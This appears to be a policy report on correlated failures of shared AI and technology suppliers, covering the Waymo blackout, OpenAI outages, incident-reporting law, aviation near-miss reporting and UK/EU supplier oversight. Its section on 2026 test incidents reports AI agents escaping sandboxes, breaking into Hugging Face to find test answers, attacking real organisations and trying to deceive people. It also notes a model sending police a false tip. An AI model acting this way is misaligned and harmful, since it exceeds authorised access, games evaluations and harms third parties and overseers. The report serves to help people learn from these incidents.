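On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to cross, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks early on as a precaution, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time so many cars asked at once that a backlog formed, and some waited in the road.

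In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though not all were at dark signals. Requests rose sharply at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 p.m. At a hearing in March, the company said it had 70 remote staff for about 3,000 cars nationwide, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). That is about one person for every 43 cars, which may be plenty when cars need help at different times.

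The city's records support the outline of Waymo's account but describe much more disruption. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Waymo's hotline for emergency dispatchers was another backup that was too small for a failure that affected many cars at once. Dispatchers called it 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold.

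Waymo said its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first few hours. But firefighters arriving at the substation where the power cut began found a Waymo blocking traffic at 2:20 p.m., and dispatchers started calling the hotline at about 3 p.m. These problems may have had other causes, but they were warnings that Waymo could have acted on. Most reports to the city came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service. This shows how hard it is to stop a fleet safely, since cars already on the road still had to park or get back to a depot through the traffic.

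Waymo said it received more requests for help than its staff could answer. This is plausible and fits the delays on its hotline, but neither of its accounts says how many requests it received, how long they waited or how many staff were on duty. Waymo also emphasised that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. This figure may include cars that first blocked a junction for several minutes, since over 96% of the long stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

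Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark an area as having no power. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) quotes Waymo's product director as saying that cars can then cross without requesting help. This should work better than hiring more staff because it reduces the number of requests, like the fixed rule in the backlog example. It also removes a human check from some crossings, so the cars' software has to handle them safely without one. The changes deal only with dark signals, so an earthquake that blocked roads or cut phone networks could still cause a surge of requests.

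At the hearing, Waymo said it had improved staffing for major incidents but gave no numbers, and it would not commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" notices directly into its software. Since July 2026, a state law has required driverless car operators to connect emergency workers to a person within 30 seconds. That would have helped on 20 December only if the person who answered could get the car moved. City officials and Waymo agree that the company relies too much on emergency workers to remove its cars, according to a summary of the hearing by SFCTA, the county's transport authority. In effect, Waymo was relying partly on firefighters to move its cars when they already had more calls than usual.

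### One supplier, several products

OpenAI's outage on 25 July 2026 was its fourth service incident in four days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026). It disrupted ChatGPT, Codex and the API that other companies' software uses to access OpenAI's models. A firm whose automated system failed that morning could not rely on its employees using ChatGPT instead, because ChatGPT and the API depended on the same internal login service.

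The response also failed to prevent a second disruption. Engineers ended the first by removing the faulty configuration, then tried to block it from returning. OpenAI found that a bug in its release system had kept the block from working properly, so an automatic process reinstalled the configuration 94 minutes after service had recovered. A customer that had moved to another supplier and switched back as soon as service recovered would have had to move again. It is safer to return in stages and keep the backup running for several hours.

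### Drills and lost skills

A manual backup depends on people who can still do the work. In Shelby's example, a firm introduces an AI assistant for customer queries but keeps a staffed contact centre that could take over. If managers then cut the centre's staff because the assistant handles most queries, the firm loses its backup without anybody deciding to remove it. Shelby calls such a backup "fictional", even if it is still in the firm's plans.

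Skills can disappear even if the number of staff stays the same. If a fifth of a team leaves each year and new employees learn only to supervise the AI system, about half the team will never have done the work by hand after three years. The rest will be out of practice. Suppose the team in the backlog example can now handle 12 cases an hour instead of 20. It can still handle the usual five an hour, so its managers notice nothing. But after the two-hour shared fault, it has 976 cases waiting and needs about 139 hours to clear them, more than twice as long as before.

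A drill can reveal this weakness before a real failure does, as it can with a backup model. The firm turns the AI system off for a few hours and measures how many cases people complete and how many they get wrong. The firm can also keep people in practice by sending them a small share of the normal work every day, although they do that work more slowly than the AI system would.

The drill should also simulate a failure that hits many firms at once, when the supplier's phone line is busy and competitors can't help. After the 23 July outage, OpenAI planned more tests of losing traffic across a whole region and recovering from it. San Francisco wants the state to make driverless car companies test their emergency plans with city agencies, with stricter requirements for larger fleets. Regulators can also run sector-wide exercises to find out whether many firms are relying on the same backup.

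### A useful public account

Other firms can learn from a failure only if they know how it happened. A useful account records when the fault began, when staff noticed it, when they started to respond and when service recovered. It estimates how many people the fault affected and how badly, and explains what caused it and why existing checks missed it. It also includes responses that failed, and separates changes the company has made from those it has planned.

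OpenAI's account of 25 July does some of this well. It gives the start and end of both disruptions and explains why the block failed. But it says only that "some users" had errors, and doesn't say when engineers noticed them. It reports that OpenAI has fixed the bug in the release system, but uses the phrase "implemented or are working on" for the company's other improvements, so a customer can't tell whether the same kind of configuration error could still reach every user.

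In its first account, Waymo gave the number of successful crossings but not the number of long stops. The company had claimed that its data on stops was confidential, and released the total in January after the regulator asked. San Francisco still had no access to the location or duration of each stop, which it wanted for planning emergency routes. The city's records revealed the ambulance delay. A company often cannot see the harm its failure causes to others, so the most complete account of a shared failure will usually need evidence from the people affected as well as from the company responsible.

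## Reporting incidents and sharing warnings

A company can investigate its own failure thoroughly and never learn that other firms had the same one. To discover a shared fault, somebody has to receive reports from many firms and compare them.

Suppose 100 firms each average two unexplained errors of a certain kind per month, and a shared fault then adds one more at each firm. Each firm would see three or more errors in about a third of ordinary months anyway, so three errors give it little reason to worry. A body that receives every firm's reports expects 200 errors and now gets about 300. Chance usually moves that total by only about 14, so the rise is unmistakable.

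If the firms report only one error in ten, the body expects 20 reports and gets 30. Chance alone would produce that many reports in a month about once in four years, so the rise justifies an investigation but doesn't prove a shared fault. Firms might also have become more willing to report.

### From a fault to a warning

If an accounting firm's monitoring shows that its AI agent has paid four suppliers twice, someone first has to decide whether the model, the firm's own software or an employee caused the event, whether it did harm or was a near miss, and whether it meets a legal definition that requires a report. Experts have not agreed on what counts as an AI incident, so two firms may classify the same event differently.

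The firm then notifies the developer, which notifies a regulator if the law requires it. The firm should send its first report without waiting to learn the cause. The report gives the time, the effects, the model version and the other software involved, and the firm corrects it later.

During the investigation, the developer looks for other customers with the same problem, and the regulator compares the report with those from other developers. Suppose they find eleven more firms with double payments. The firms use three different models, but all connect to their banks through the same payment program. The fault is then probably in that program, which no single developer could have learned from its own records.

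The last step is a warning to everyone who uses the payment program. It explains how to check for the fault and what to do until a repair is ready. It leaves out the name of the firm that reported the problem and any detail that would help a thief. Recipients should reply to say whether they found the fault, because otherwise the sender can't tell how far it has spread.

### Tests that reached outside systems

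In the summer of 2026, three AI developers and a government laboratory disclosed that models had acted against outside computer systems without permission. All the incidents happened during tests of the models' hacking ability. Testers often switch off a model's usual safeguards for such tests to see the most it can do.

OpenAI's models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for the test answers. Anthropic's models had internet access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside company that tests models for several developers. The models attacked real organisations, which they mostly mistook for part of the exercise. Meta's model also reached an outside company during a test with Irregular. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately allowed internet access in its test, and AI agents tried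 to deceive real people and insert harmful code into a public software project. AISI found no resulting harm.

| Tester | When the models acted | What revealed it | Who learned of it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11 July (Hugging Face) | Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and OpenAI noticed unusual activity | Hugging Face, about ten days later; the public, 21 July |
| Anthropic | April to July | A review of old tests, begun on 23 July | Irregular and the affected organisations, from 27 July; the public, 30 July |
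| Meta | Not published | Not published | The public, 6 August, through a press report that Meta confirmed |
| AISI | 25–28 July | A security alert on 28 July | GitHub, which hosts the software project, before AISI published its account |

OpenAI had its own warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that about a month before 27 June, an internal team saw agents going online without permission and using an improvised message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about the message board, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue. Two weeks later the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI has conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". These were near misses that the company could have acted on without outside information.

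Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI confirmed its role only the following week. In the meantime, on 19 July, OpenAI's agents also broke into some of OpenAI's internal systems. If the two companies had matched their records as soon as Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI might have stopped its tests in time to prevent this.

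Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began reviewing its own tests on 23 July because of the disclosure that OpenAI (2026) had published two days earlier. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests that day, and by the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. The two affected organisations it had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything. In a later, larger review, Anthropic counted four incidents, all in tests built by the same partner.

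Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that one faulty test scenario misled models from several of its customers. The scenario used an invented company name that happened to match a real website. If somebody had noticed the first incident in April and told Irregular, it could have corrected the scenario and its internet settings for every customer. Nobody did, partly because such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the advanced simulations, so better monitoring would have been needed before anyone could report the problem. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model was among those that reached outside systems in Irregular's tests, although the Hugging Face intrusion began in OpenAI's own test environment.

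The strongest case for faster sharing comes from AISI's test. Anthropic had identified its incidents by 24 July, and one of them involved its model Mythos 5. The unauthorised activity in AISI's test began the next day, and AISI's *Incident Report* attributes 17 of the 19 catalogued actions to Mythos 5. Anthropic published its findings two days after AISI stopped the test. A private warning to other testers on 24 July might have prevented most of the unauthorised activity. It might also have made no difference, since OpenAI's disclosure was already public and AISI admits it was slow to reconsider whether open internet access was still safe.

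Other discoveries took longer. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) reports that the research lab Transluce told the Canadian government on 28 September about failed attempts to hack Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June. Transluce did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI, but said the tactics resembled those of agents it had linked to the company.

### What the law requires

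Rules in the EU, California and New York require developers to report some incidents. The EU's AI Act sets a general duty, and the code of practice for general-purpose models adds deadlines for companies that have signed it. California's SB 53 is the frontier AI law described in the previous section, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar but takes effect only on 1 January 2027.

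| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of frontier models (over 10²⁶ training operations) | Developers of frontier models |
| What counts | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment. The code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury from loss of control or from stolen or altered model weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | Closely follows California |
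| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Recipient | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, the police or another suitable authority | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
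| Confidentiality | Officials must protect trade secrets | Exempt from public-records requests | Largely as in California |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, for large developers | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

IRMI, an insurance publisher, notes that only New York's attorney general can enforce the RAISE Act, so someone harmed by an unreported incident cannot sue under it. Illinois has also passed a law that covers incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

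The Hugging Face intrusion was an early test of California's law. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, but Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state found the incident did not meet the reporting threshold. Most of the law's incident categories require actual death, injury or catastrophic harm. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* puts the catastrophic level at fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators limited some categories to incidents that cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million before passing the law.

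New York's shorter deadline would not have helped here, because its definition is so similar. The EU code seems more likely to cover this kind of intrusion, since it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) still listed sufficient reporting of serious incidents as something California needs to secure.

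California's reports are also a poor basis for finding shared faults. Under the law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists the same four items for New York. Neither list includes the model version, the cloud provider, outside testers or other shared components, so an official with two reports about the same faulty test scenario might not be able to connect them. The EU code is better in this respect because it requires updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

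California's law also has no procedure for warning other developers. The Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. It must also send the legislature and the governor an anonymised summary each year. If a developer reports an incident in February 2027, it might not appear in a summary until January 2028. That is soon enough for lawmakers who want evidence for future rules, but a company whose system could have the same fault needs to know within days.

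Nobody outside government can yet judge how well these duties work. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, and the AI Act doesn't require the Commission to publish a similar count for general-purpose models. A low count in California's summary could mean that serious incidents are rare, that companies miss them, or that most fall below the threshold.

These schemes leave out deployers, who often see harm that the developer does not. California lets any member of the public submit a report, but its Office of Emergency Services has to review only those from developers. The AI Act has separate reporting rules for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, but many ordinary business uses fall outside that class.

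### Databases built from news reports

Two public databases collect reports of AI incidents without relying on companies to submit them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that finds news stories about AI with software and summarises them with AI. The AI Incident Database relies more on people, who submit reports and group those about the same event.

The OECD's entry on the outages of 3 September 2026, *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally*, shows the limits of this approach. It reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok failed at the same time and that thousands of users lost access, though the explanation below the summary leaves out Gemini. The entry gives no cause, duration or precise number of users, so readers can't tell from it whether the services shared a fault. It does show that the press noticed the outages and that the monitor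 classifies such a disruption as an incident.

Entry counts are also unreliable. The monitor has two entries for Meta's incident, *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) and *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026). According to the first, the model modified an outside company's systems, but according to the second, no damage occurred. The monitor dates another entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), to 1 September, although the events took place between April and July. The AI Incident Database avoids some of this duplication. It groups twelve reports on the Hugging Face intrusion under one number and dates the intrusion to 11 July.

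Even a perfectly edited database of news stories would reflect press coverage as well as the number of incidents. If incidents fell from 1,000 to 800 a year while the share reported in the news rose from 10% to 20%, the database's annual entries would rise from 100 to 160, and a reader might conclude that AI was becoming more dangerous. To calculate a failure rate, researchers would also need to know how many people use each system and how often.

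Journalists are more likely to hear about a chatbot that stops working for millions of people than about a credit model that wrongly rejects a few applicants at each of fifty banks. The databases are therefore least useful for finding correlated errors that are hard to notice, which are the errors a sector would most need help to find. They are most useful for collecting examples, tracing how a known failure unfolded and finding cases that deserve investigation.

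### Sharing between developers

Developers can warn one another without waiting for a regulator or a journalist. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement for members to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Such channels can be fast, and they let engineers exchange technical details that would be dangerous to publish.

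The channel does not seem to have carried an early warning in July 2026. Anthropic says it began its review in response to OpenAI's public disclosure, which suggests that no private warning had prompted one earlier. OpenAI's agents had been going online without permission since about late May. If OpenAI had told other developers about this in June, Anthropic could have started its search several weeks earlier and might have found the April incident in time to prevent some of the others.

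A shared supplier such as Irregular is well placed to send warnings because it works with several developers and can see when the same fault affects more than one, but its contracts and its customers' wishes may prevent it from doing so. Irregular says it repaired the fault before Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July but delayed its own public account until the relevant customers had commented. The delay left no known fault active in its tests, but other testing companies had to wait longer for the details.

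Irregular now wants clearer arrangements for sharing information between organisations, including a framework, agreed in advance, for handing over records of what a model did. Advance agreement makes sense because lawyers are unlikely to settle the terms quickly during an incident. The terms should also limit the exchange to safety information, because competitors that discuss prices or launch dates could break competition law.

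### How aviation learns from near misses

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely fly after the controller cleared them to approach. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake near the same airport and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but had no established way to warn those at other airlines.

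The disaster led the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, to set up a national system for reporting near misses. Many pilots didn't trust the FAA, which could take away their licences, so since 1976 the space agency NASA has received the reports instead. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all file them. NASA's analysts, who include experienced pilots and controllers, remove identifying details, look for patterns, and alert those who can correct a hazard.

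The FAA also gives people a reason to report. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and files a report within ten days, the FAA can still record the violation but normally does not impose a penalty. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The system has received more than two million reports. NASA cautions that it can't use them to calculate how often a problem occurs, because reporting is voluntary.

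Flying has become much safer since the 1970s, but it is hard to tell how much incident reporting contributed, because airlines also introduced better aircraft, better training and instruments that warn of high ground ahead. The strongest evidence that reporting helps comes from individual cases in which a report led someone to correct a confusing chart or procedure before it caused an accident.

An incident reporting system for AI could let engineers, outside testers and deployers report to a technical body that cannot fine them. The engineers who saw OpenAI's agents using a message board in late May could have reported it to such a body, even though no law required them to. SB 53 protects some employees who raise concerns, but LawAI notes that it does not protect companies that evaluate models from retaliation. These companies are among the most likely to see one fault affect several developers.

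Anonymity would be harder to provide than in aviation. There are many thousands of airline pilots, so a report from one of them is hard to trace once NASA removes the name and flight number. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, and a report that mentions an unusual test or an unreleased model may identify one of them. The body could publish the fault and the remedy and omit the circumstances, but other companies would then learn less.

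### Why companies hold back

A company that admits a failure can expect investigations and lawsuits. Axios reports that the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI the week the company published its technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion. Other state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents. A lawyer might reasonably advise the next company to say as little as possible. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta confirmed its incident only after a newspaper had revealed it, and promised to give a full account later.

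Legal risk has not stopped all disclosure. Anthropic looked for its own incidents and published them before anyone else had exposed them, and in the autumn it disclosed that a Claude model had sent a false tip about a murder to a police website. But a system that relies on companies to take that risk voluntarily will miss many failures. A regulator could promise not to use a report filed promptly as evidence against the company that filed it, and still investigate the same facts by other means. The promise should not cover deliberate concealment, and the company should still have to tell the people it harmed.

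Companies also want to protect trade secrets. According to CalMatters (2025), California may redact what companies describe as trade secrets from the reports it shares with legislators. Some of this secrecy is justified, since a report may describe a security hole that has not been fixed. However, a warning rarely needs to reveal how a company trains its models. Irregular's customers needed to know that a test had open internet access and that an invented name matched a real website, and neither fact would have helped a competitor build a better model.

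If companies reported every oddity, the recipient could get more reports than it can handle. In Anthropic's larger review, a first scan for possible signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts for a second check by Claude. The whole review confirmed four incidents. Companies would have to screen cases in this way before reporting them. They could report serious incidents to the regulator at once, with a full description of each, and near misses in a monthly batch. Each near miss could go on a standard form that lists the model version and shared components, so that software can group similar cases and an analyst needs to read only a few from each group.

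Raising the threshold also reduces the number of reports, but it excludes many of the failures a shared model can cause. Suppose a fault in a popular AI billing agent overcharges ten million people by $20 each. The loss totals $200 million, but the developer has no duty to report it in California because nobody dies and the damage is below a billion dollars. In the EU, the developer could argue that a loss of $20 is not serious harm to property. An AI outage that stops thousands of firms for a morning may also go unreported there, because the Act's infrastructure category covers only serious and irreversible disruption.

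A duty to report faults based on how widely they spread could fill this gap. For example, a developer might have to report any fault that affects more than 100,000 users or 100 deployers, even if the harm to each is small. The developer would probably have to estimate at first how many were affected, but the estimate would still let a regulator identify widespread faults. Other developers could then check their own models for the same problem.

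## Supervising shared suppliers and testing the whole system

Incident reports help a regulator find shared faults that have already happened. To prevent such faults, someone has to know in advance which suppliers a sector has in common and be able to make those suppliers change. A single bank can't see its competitors' contracts, so it doesn't know which suppliers they share or how many of them would turn to the same backup. It is also one customer among thousands, so a large supplier has little reason to redesign a data centre for it. Even a bank that leaves a shared supplier remains exposed, because the banks that stayed may owe it money.

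Financial regulators have gone furthest in supervising shared suppliers and testing the whole system. They could already demand records from every bank, and central banks have a direct interest in preventing the system from failing because they often have to lend when it does.

They have still moved slowly. HM Treasury (2024), the UK's finance ministry, says the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system, began monitoring the risk from shared suppliers in 2017. In 2021 the committee concluded that reliance on a few cloud companies could endanger financial stability unless regulators oversaw those companies more directly. Parliament created the powers for this oversight in 2023, the detailed rules took effect in January 2025, and oversight of the first suppliers began in July 2026.

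### How direct oversight works

The regulator first collects data on who depends on whom. Suppose five banks handle 35%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5% of a country's payments. The banks with 35% and 20% rent computers from supplier X, those with 25% and 15% rent from supplier Y, and the smallest runs its own. Going by the banks' contracts, a failure at X would stop 55% of payments. But if Y keeps its login system in X's data centre, the same failure would stop 95%. The regulator can discover this only by asking the suppliers as well as the banks.

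The regulator then identifies the suppliers whose failure could threaten the whole system. It looks at what each service does, how many firms use it and how quickly they could replace it. Size alone is a poor guide, because a company that sells office software to every bank may matter less than a small one that connects a few large banks to the payment system.

Designation makes the supplier legally subject to oversight. According to Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties*, a UK financial regulator usually recommends a supplier to the Treasury. If the Treasury sees merit in the case, it writes to the company, which then has three months to respond. The whole process takes about six months.

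A designated supplier takes on duties to keep its services running. Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* (2026) lists scenario testing, self-assessments, and phased incident reports to regulators and affected firms. Regulators can also order a review by an outside expert. Claims Journal (2024) adds that suppliers must cooperate with regulators during an incident and document how they manage risks.

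A scenario test might assume that a cloud supplier has lost a region's login system at the end of the month, when firms pay salaries. The supplier has to show how long recovery would take and which customers it would restore first. Left to itself, it might start with the customers who pay most, but the regulator would probably want the payment system restored first.

Enforcement is the weakest step. The British regulators can give a supplier directions, censure it publicly and, as a last resort, restrict its services to financial firms. But they designate a supplier because banks can't easily do without it, so cutting it off would cause much of the disruption that the regime exists to prevent. The threat of restriction is therefore credible only if banks have arranged backups they can switch to.

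### The nine British suppliers

The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered the units of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle that sell cloud services in the UK. The Bank of England oversees them jointly with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises conduct and markets (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026).

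*UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Treasury justified its choice partly by finding that more than 65% of UK organisations rely on these four providers. The figure shows concentration but gives little indication of how large any one failure would be, because it combines four companies, includes organisations outside finance, and does not distinguish critical uses, such as a bank's payment system, from minor ones, such as its staff canteen's booking page.

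On 17 November the Treasury designated BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 as critical third parties, bringing the total to nine. Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, notes that oversight applies only to specific systemic services these companies provide. The government expects the number of designations to stay small. Banks remain responsible for managing the risks from their own suppliers.

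The suppliers' public replies were friendly. BlackRock looked forward to working with the regulators, Bottomline and Broadridge supported their aims, and Bloomberg asked for "a coherent global approach". These replies are weak evidence of the suppliers' actual views, since a company has little to gain from quarrelling with a new overseer.

Form3, a payments company, told Wraight that it runs its service across several clouds at once. This protects the service if any one of them fails, but it also makes one critical supplier dependent on others. A regulator that tested each of the nine suppliers separately could miss a failure that spreads from one to another.

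The regime is too new to tell whether it prevents failures. If suppliers shorten their recovery times or change how they release updates, that would be early evidence that it is having an effect. A year without a major outage would prove little, because such outages are rare anyway.

### What follows from leaving out AI developers

None of the nine is a company that mainly develops AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop models, but the Treasury designated their cloud units. A model sold through one of those clouds may fall under the oversight, depending on which services the regulators treat as systemic.

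If a bank uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the regulators can ask Amazon how it would recover from a power cut, but they have no comparable power to ask Anthropic how it tests a change to the model before that change reaches every bank at once. If the bank buys directly from Anthropic, its supplier is outside the regime altogether. The regulators can still question the bank, but a customer may know little about what went wrong inside its supplier, as the long search for Claude's faults in 2025 showed.

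In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises financial policy, called on the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, and said it was unclear why the Treasury had been "so slow". The government met part of this demand in July by designating cloud providers. According to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026), the committee welcomed the designations but said the government may need to consider specific AI firms as their use in finance expands.

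Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, told the committee that an AI provider could qualify under the law if its failure would threaten financial stability (Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). The disagreement is about whether any developer meets that test yet.

The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) supports waiting. The committee found little evidence that firms were using advanced AI for core decisions such as lending, insurance underwriting or trading. One reason was that firms thought such systems too hard to interpret and predict for important work. If a developer's failure would only briefly interrupt tasks such as summarising documents, it does not yet threaten the financial system.

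But the FPC also expected the risk to grow, possibly quickly, as the technology improved and firms changed their minds. Suppose 10% of a country's payments depend on one developer's model, the share doubles every six months, and designation takes six months. If the regulators recommend designation when the share reaches 20%, it will be 40% by the time the process ends, and the supplier will still need time to build and test whatever the regulators require. If they start at 10%, the process will end at 20%. The Bank and the FCA gather much of their evidence from a survey they run every two years, which is too infrequent to track such fast growth.

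The best course would be to prepare designations now without making them. The regulators could ask banks which models support payments, lending and trading, and update the answers every quarter. They could also agree with the largest developers how to exchange information in an emergency. These steps cost much less than full oversight and remove most of the delay in making a designation later.

Designating a supplier would still leave a gap, because the duties are mainly about keeping its service available. A model that wrongly rejects the same loan applicants at twenty banks can pass every recovery test. To catch this, regulators would have to audit errors across the banks, and they would need staff who can evaluate models as well as data centres.

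Oversight can even encourage banks to depend on a supplier. The FCA stresses that designating a supplier as critical does not mean authorising it, but a bank's purchasing department might reasonably prefer a supplier that three regulators inspect. If enough banks choose it, the supplier becomes more critical.

### The European Union's version

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, serves much the same purpose. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* reports that EU authorities designated 19 critical technology providers, including Amazon Web Services, Bloomberg, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services. That first list, from November 2025, also includes no company whose main business is developing AI models.

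| | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | The Treasury, usually on a regulator's recommendation | The three EU authorities for banking, insurance and markets |
| Suppliers designated | 9 by November 2026 | 19 on the first list |
| Who oversees them | Three regulators jointly | One of the three authorities leads for each supplier |
| Main pressure on the supplier | Directions, public censure, limits on its services | Recommendations, and daily penalties for refusing to cooperate |

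DORA is stronger than the British regime at collecting data. Every financial firm it covers must keep a register, in a standard format, of its technology contracts and the subcontractors that support its important functions. Authorities can combine the registers into the kind of map that revealed the 95% dependency in the example. But the registers describe contracts, and a contract for "customer service software" may not name the AI model the software uses.

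Penalties under DORA can reach 1% of a supplier's average daily worldwide turnover, charged daily for up to six months. For a supplier that earns €36.5 billion a year, that is €1 million a day, or about €180 million over six months. The penalty applies when a supplier refuses to provide information, admit inspectors or report on remedies, but not when it rejects a recommendation. If a supplier does reject one, national regulators can act through the banks and, as a last resort, require them to suspend their use of the service, which raises the same difficulty as in Britain.

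Bloomberg and the three largest clouds are now on both lists, which explains why Bloomberg wants a coherent approach. Separate regimes could require two sets of tests, and two reports during a single outage, when engineers are busiest. A common report form would remove much of the extra work. Separate tests are easier to justify than separate reports, because two authorities are less likely than one to overlook a weakness.

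### Testing many firms at once

A supplier can pass its own test and each bank can pass its own, and the system may still fail because of how they all react. Suppose bad news lowers the price of a bond by 4%. Ten investment firms use AI systems that sell when the price falls, and for every 1% fall, each firm's sales lower the price by a further 0.08%. Those sales cause further sales, so the falls add up as a series:

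Total fall = initial fall / (1 − k)

Here k is the further fall that a 1% fall causes. It has to be below 1, or the selling never dies out.

| Firms whose systems sell | k | Total fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 4.3% |
| 5 | 0.40 | 6.7% |
| 8 | 0.64 | 11.1% |
| 10 | 0.80 | 20% |

A firm that tested its system alone would find that it adds 0.3 percentage points to a 4% fall, which seems harmless. When all ten firms sell, the fall is five times the original shock. The table also shows that the last few firms to sell add the most to the fall, so a regulator doesn't have to get every firm to act differently. Persuading two of the ten to do so would nearly halve the fall.

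A system-wide test is meant to reveal such effects before they happen. The authority writes a scenario and sends it to banks, insurers and investment funds, which report what they would buy, sell or borrow. The authority adds up the answers and checks whether they are compatible. If some firms plan to sell £30 billion of bonds and others plan to buy only £10 billion, the price has to fall further. The authority then sends the firms the worse conditions and asks again.

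The Bank of England ran its first exercise of this kind, which it calls a system-wide exploratory scenario, in 2023 and 2024 with about 50 firms. It found that some funds expected to borrow more from banks in a crisis than the banks were willing to lend. Neither side could have discovered this alone, which is good evidence that system-wide tests find things that separate ones miss. The Bank's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says it is exploring changes to the market for loans secured on government bonds in response to the exercise.

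That exercise was not about AI, and neither is the second, which is examining private markets such as lending by investment funds. The Treasury Committee demanded stress tests specifically for AI-driven market shocks. In her reply on 1 April 2026, Breeden agreed that stress testing is valuable but did not commit the Bank to a separate AI test. She said the Bank is analysing scenarios for how AI could affect the economy and markets, so that its ordinary stress tests cover a wide enough range. It is also adding AI scenarios to cyber and operational tests, and working with foreign counterparts to simulate when AI trading agents would herd, meaning all buy or sell together.

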